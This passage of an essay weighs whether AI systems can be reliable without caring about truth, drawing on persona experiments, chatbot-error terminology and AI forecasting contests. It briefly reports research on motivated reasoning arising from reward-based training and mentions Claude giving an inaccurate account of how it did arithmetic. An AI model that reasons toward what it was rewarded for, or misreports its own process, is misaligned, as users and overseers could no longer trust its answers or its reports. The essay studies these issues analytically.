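Some models reproduce the pattern of motivated reasoning when told to answer as a person with particular political views. *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025) reports that such models read Kahan's table on gun control more accurately when the correct answer agreed with their assigned views. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models without assigned politics generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, but that giving them left-wing or right-wing views polarised their responses.

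*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reran studies of human political reasoning on models with no assigned views, and the models' answers did not follow the human pattern. However, *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that motivated reasoning can emerge without a persona, during ordinary reward-based training, when a model's later instructions conflict with what the training rewarded.

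The persona experiments share a weakness that Tappin and colleagues criticised in research on gun bans. An instruction to answer as a supporter of gun control implies both what such a person already believes and what she would like to be true. The model may also simply be following the role it was given, as an actor delivers a bad argument because it is in the script.

Still, if a model can give biased answers with nothing at stake, people's biased answers alone don't show that their stakes caused the bias. The lawsuit and debating experiments avoid this problem because they assigned people's interests at random.

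### Whether human words fit chatbot errors

Words such as "confabulation" and "bullshit" may be the wrong ones for machines. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that these words, along with "hallucination", don't help us understand chatbots' errors even as metaphors. They describe three ways in which a metaphor can fail:

- The two things may be too different. Calling snakes big worms leaves out that some snakes can kill you.
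- Nobody may be able to say which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, as with "mathematics is poetry".
- The thing we are comparing it to may itself be unclear. "Life is hell" explains little, because people disagree about what hell is like.

Pantsar and Fabry prefer the plainer description that when a chatbot gives a false answer, it probably didn't learn the patterns needed for a true one during training. They think even "error" is misleading, because a system built to be right most of the time will inevitably be wrong sometimes, and they suggest "issue" instead.

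The objection that human words don't fit chatbots is strong against calling Claude's account of its arithmetic a confabulation, because nobody has shown that Claude believed the account. But it applies equally to calling chatbots indifferent to truth, since we normally call someone indifferent when she could have cared and doesn't. If the objection holds, it is also a misleading metaphor to say that chatbots "don't give a damn".

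We can compare the accuracy of a person and a computer without deciding whether the computer has beliefs. For example, if both predict whether a government will fall by June, we can score their predictions against what happens.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting allows a fair comparison because people and AI systems can answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting contests, announced in February 2026 that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

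AI systems have improved rapidly since then. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The competition had hundreds of entrants, and its questions included whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres.

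A single win in a large field is limited evidence, because luck helps decide who comes first. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that AI systems are as good as people. The writer works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, which gives him an interest in the subject, but not in playing down AI results. He also cites the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. By parity, the institute meant that it could not detect a difference, so a small one may remain.

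The systems may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year earlier. Experts thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that a system without concerns can be reliable about a wide range of subjects, if these systems do lack concerns. It also fits the human experiments. When higher stakes improved people's accuracy, it was mostly because people looked for more evidence. An AI forecaster looks for evidence because its developers built it to, and Telling the Future says it can do research in half an hour that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

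Developers can also give their systems unusually good feedback. They can restrict a system to information from before an election, have it forecast the result, change its instructions and repeat the process. A person who already knows who won can't honestly forecast the election again, and weather forecasters need years to collect that much feedback.

Good forecasts are evidence that a system is reliable, but not that it is sincere. Contests score the numbers a system submits, which could be accurate even if they don't express anything it believes.

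### Accuracy inherited from people who cared

A defender of the caring claim can reply that even if an AI system has nothing at stake, its accuracy comes from people who do. Reporters checked the news stories that a forecasting system reads, and scientists checked the results in its training text. The developers wanted to win the contest, and the human entrants were competing for a share of $5,000.

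Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that appear often in their training text, such as Einstein's birthday, and that models repeat errors found in the text. This is some evidence that the models' reliability depends partly on how careful the writers of that text were.

But people inherit most of their knowledge too. A schoolgirl who learned the distance to the Sun from a textbook is no less reliable for not having measured it herself. The defender might say that she, unlike the model, cares whether the textbook is right. But that is the original claim that the speaker's own concern matters, and the forecasting results count against it as far as reliability goes. If it is enough that someone else cared at an earlier stage, a speaker can be reliable without caring.

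Copying also can't fully explain success at forecasting, because nobody had written down the answers when the systems made their predictions. The systems may have got their facts and methods from people, but they still had to apply these to new cases.

Models are trained on text by people who cared about getting the facts right, and also on text by people who cared more about defending their party or selling a phone. A model with a political persona can reproduce the partisan slant, and one trained on approval can reproduce the sales talk. If the writers' concerns explain a model's accuracy, they probably explain some of its errors too.

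A cleaner test would use a system that learned only from instruments, such as thermometers and barometers, and improved by comparing its predictions with later readings. Such a system would have no careful writers to copy. People would still have built the instruments and chosen what to measure, but if that counts as inherited concern, no machine could be a counterexample.
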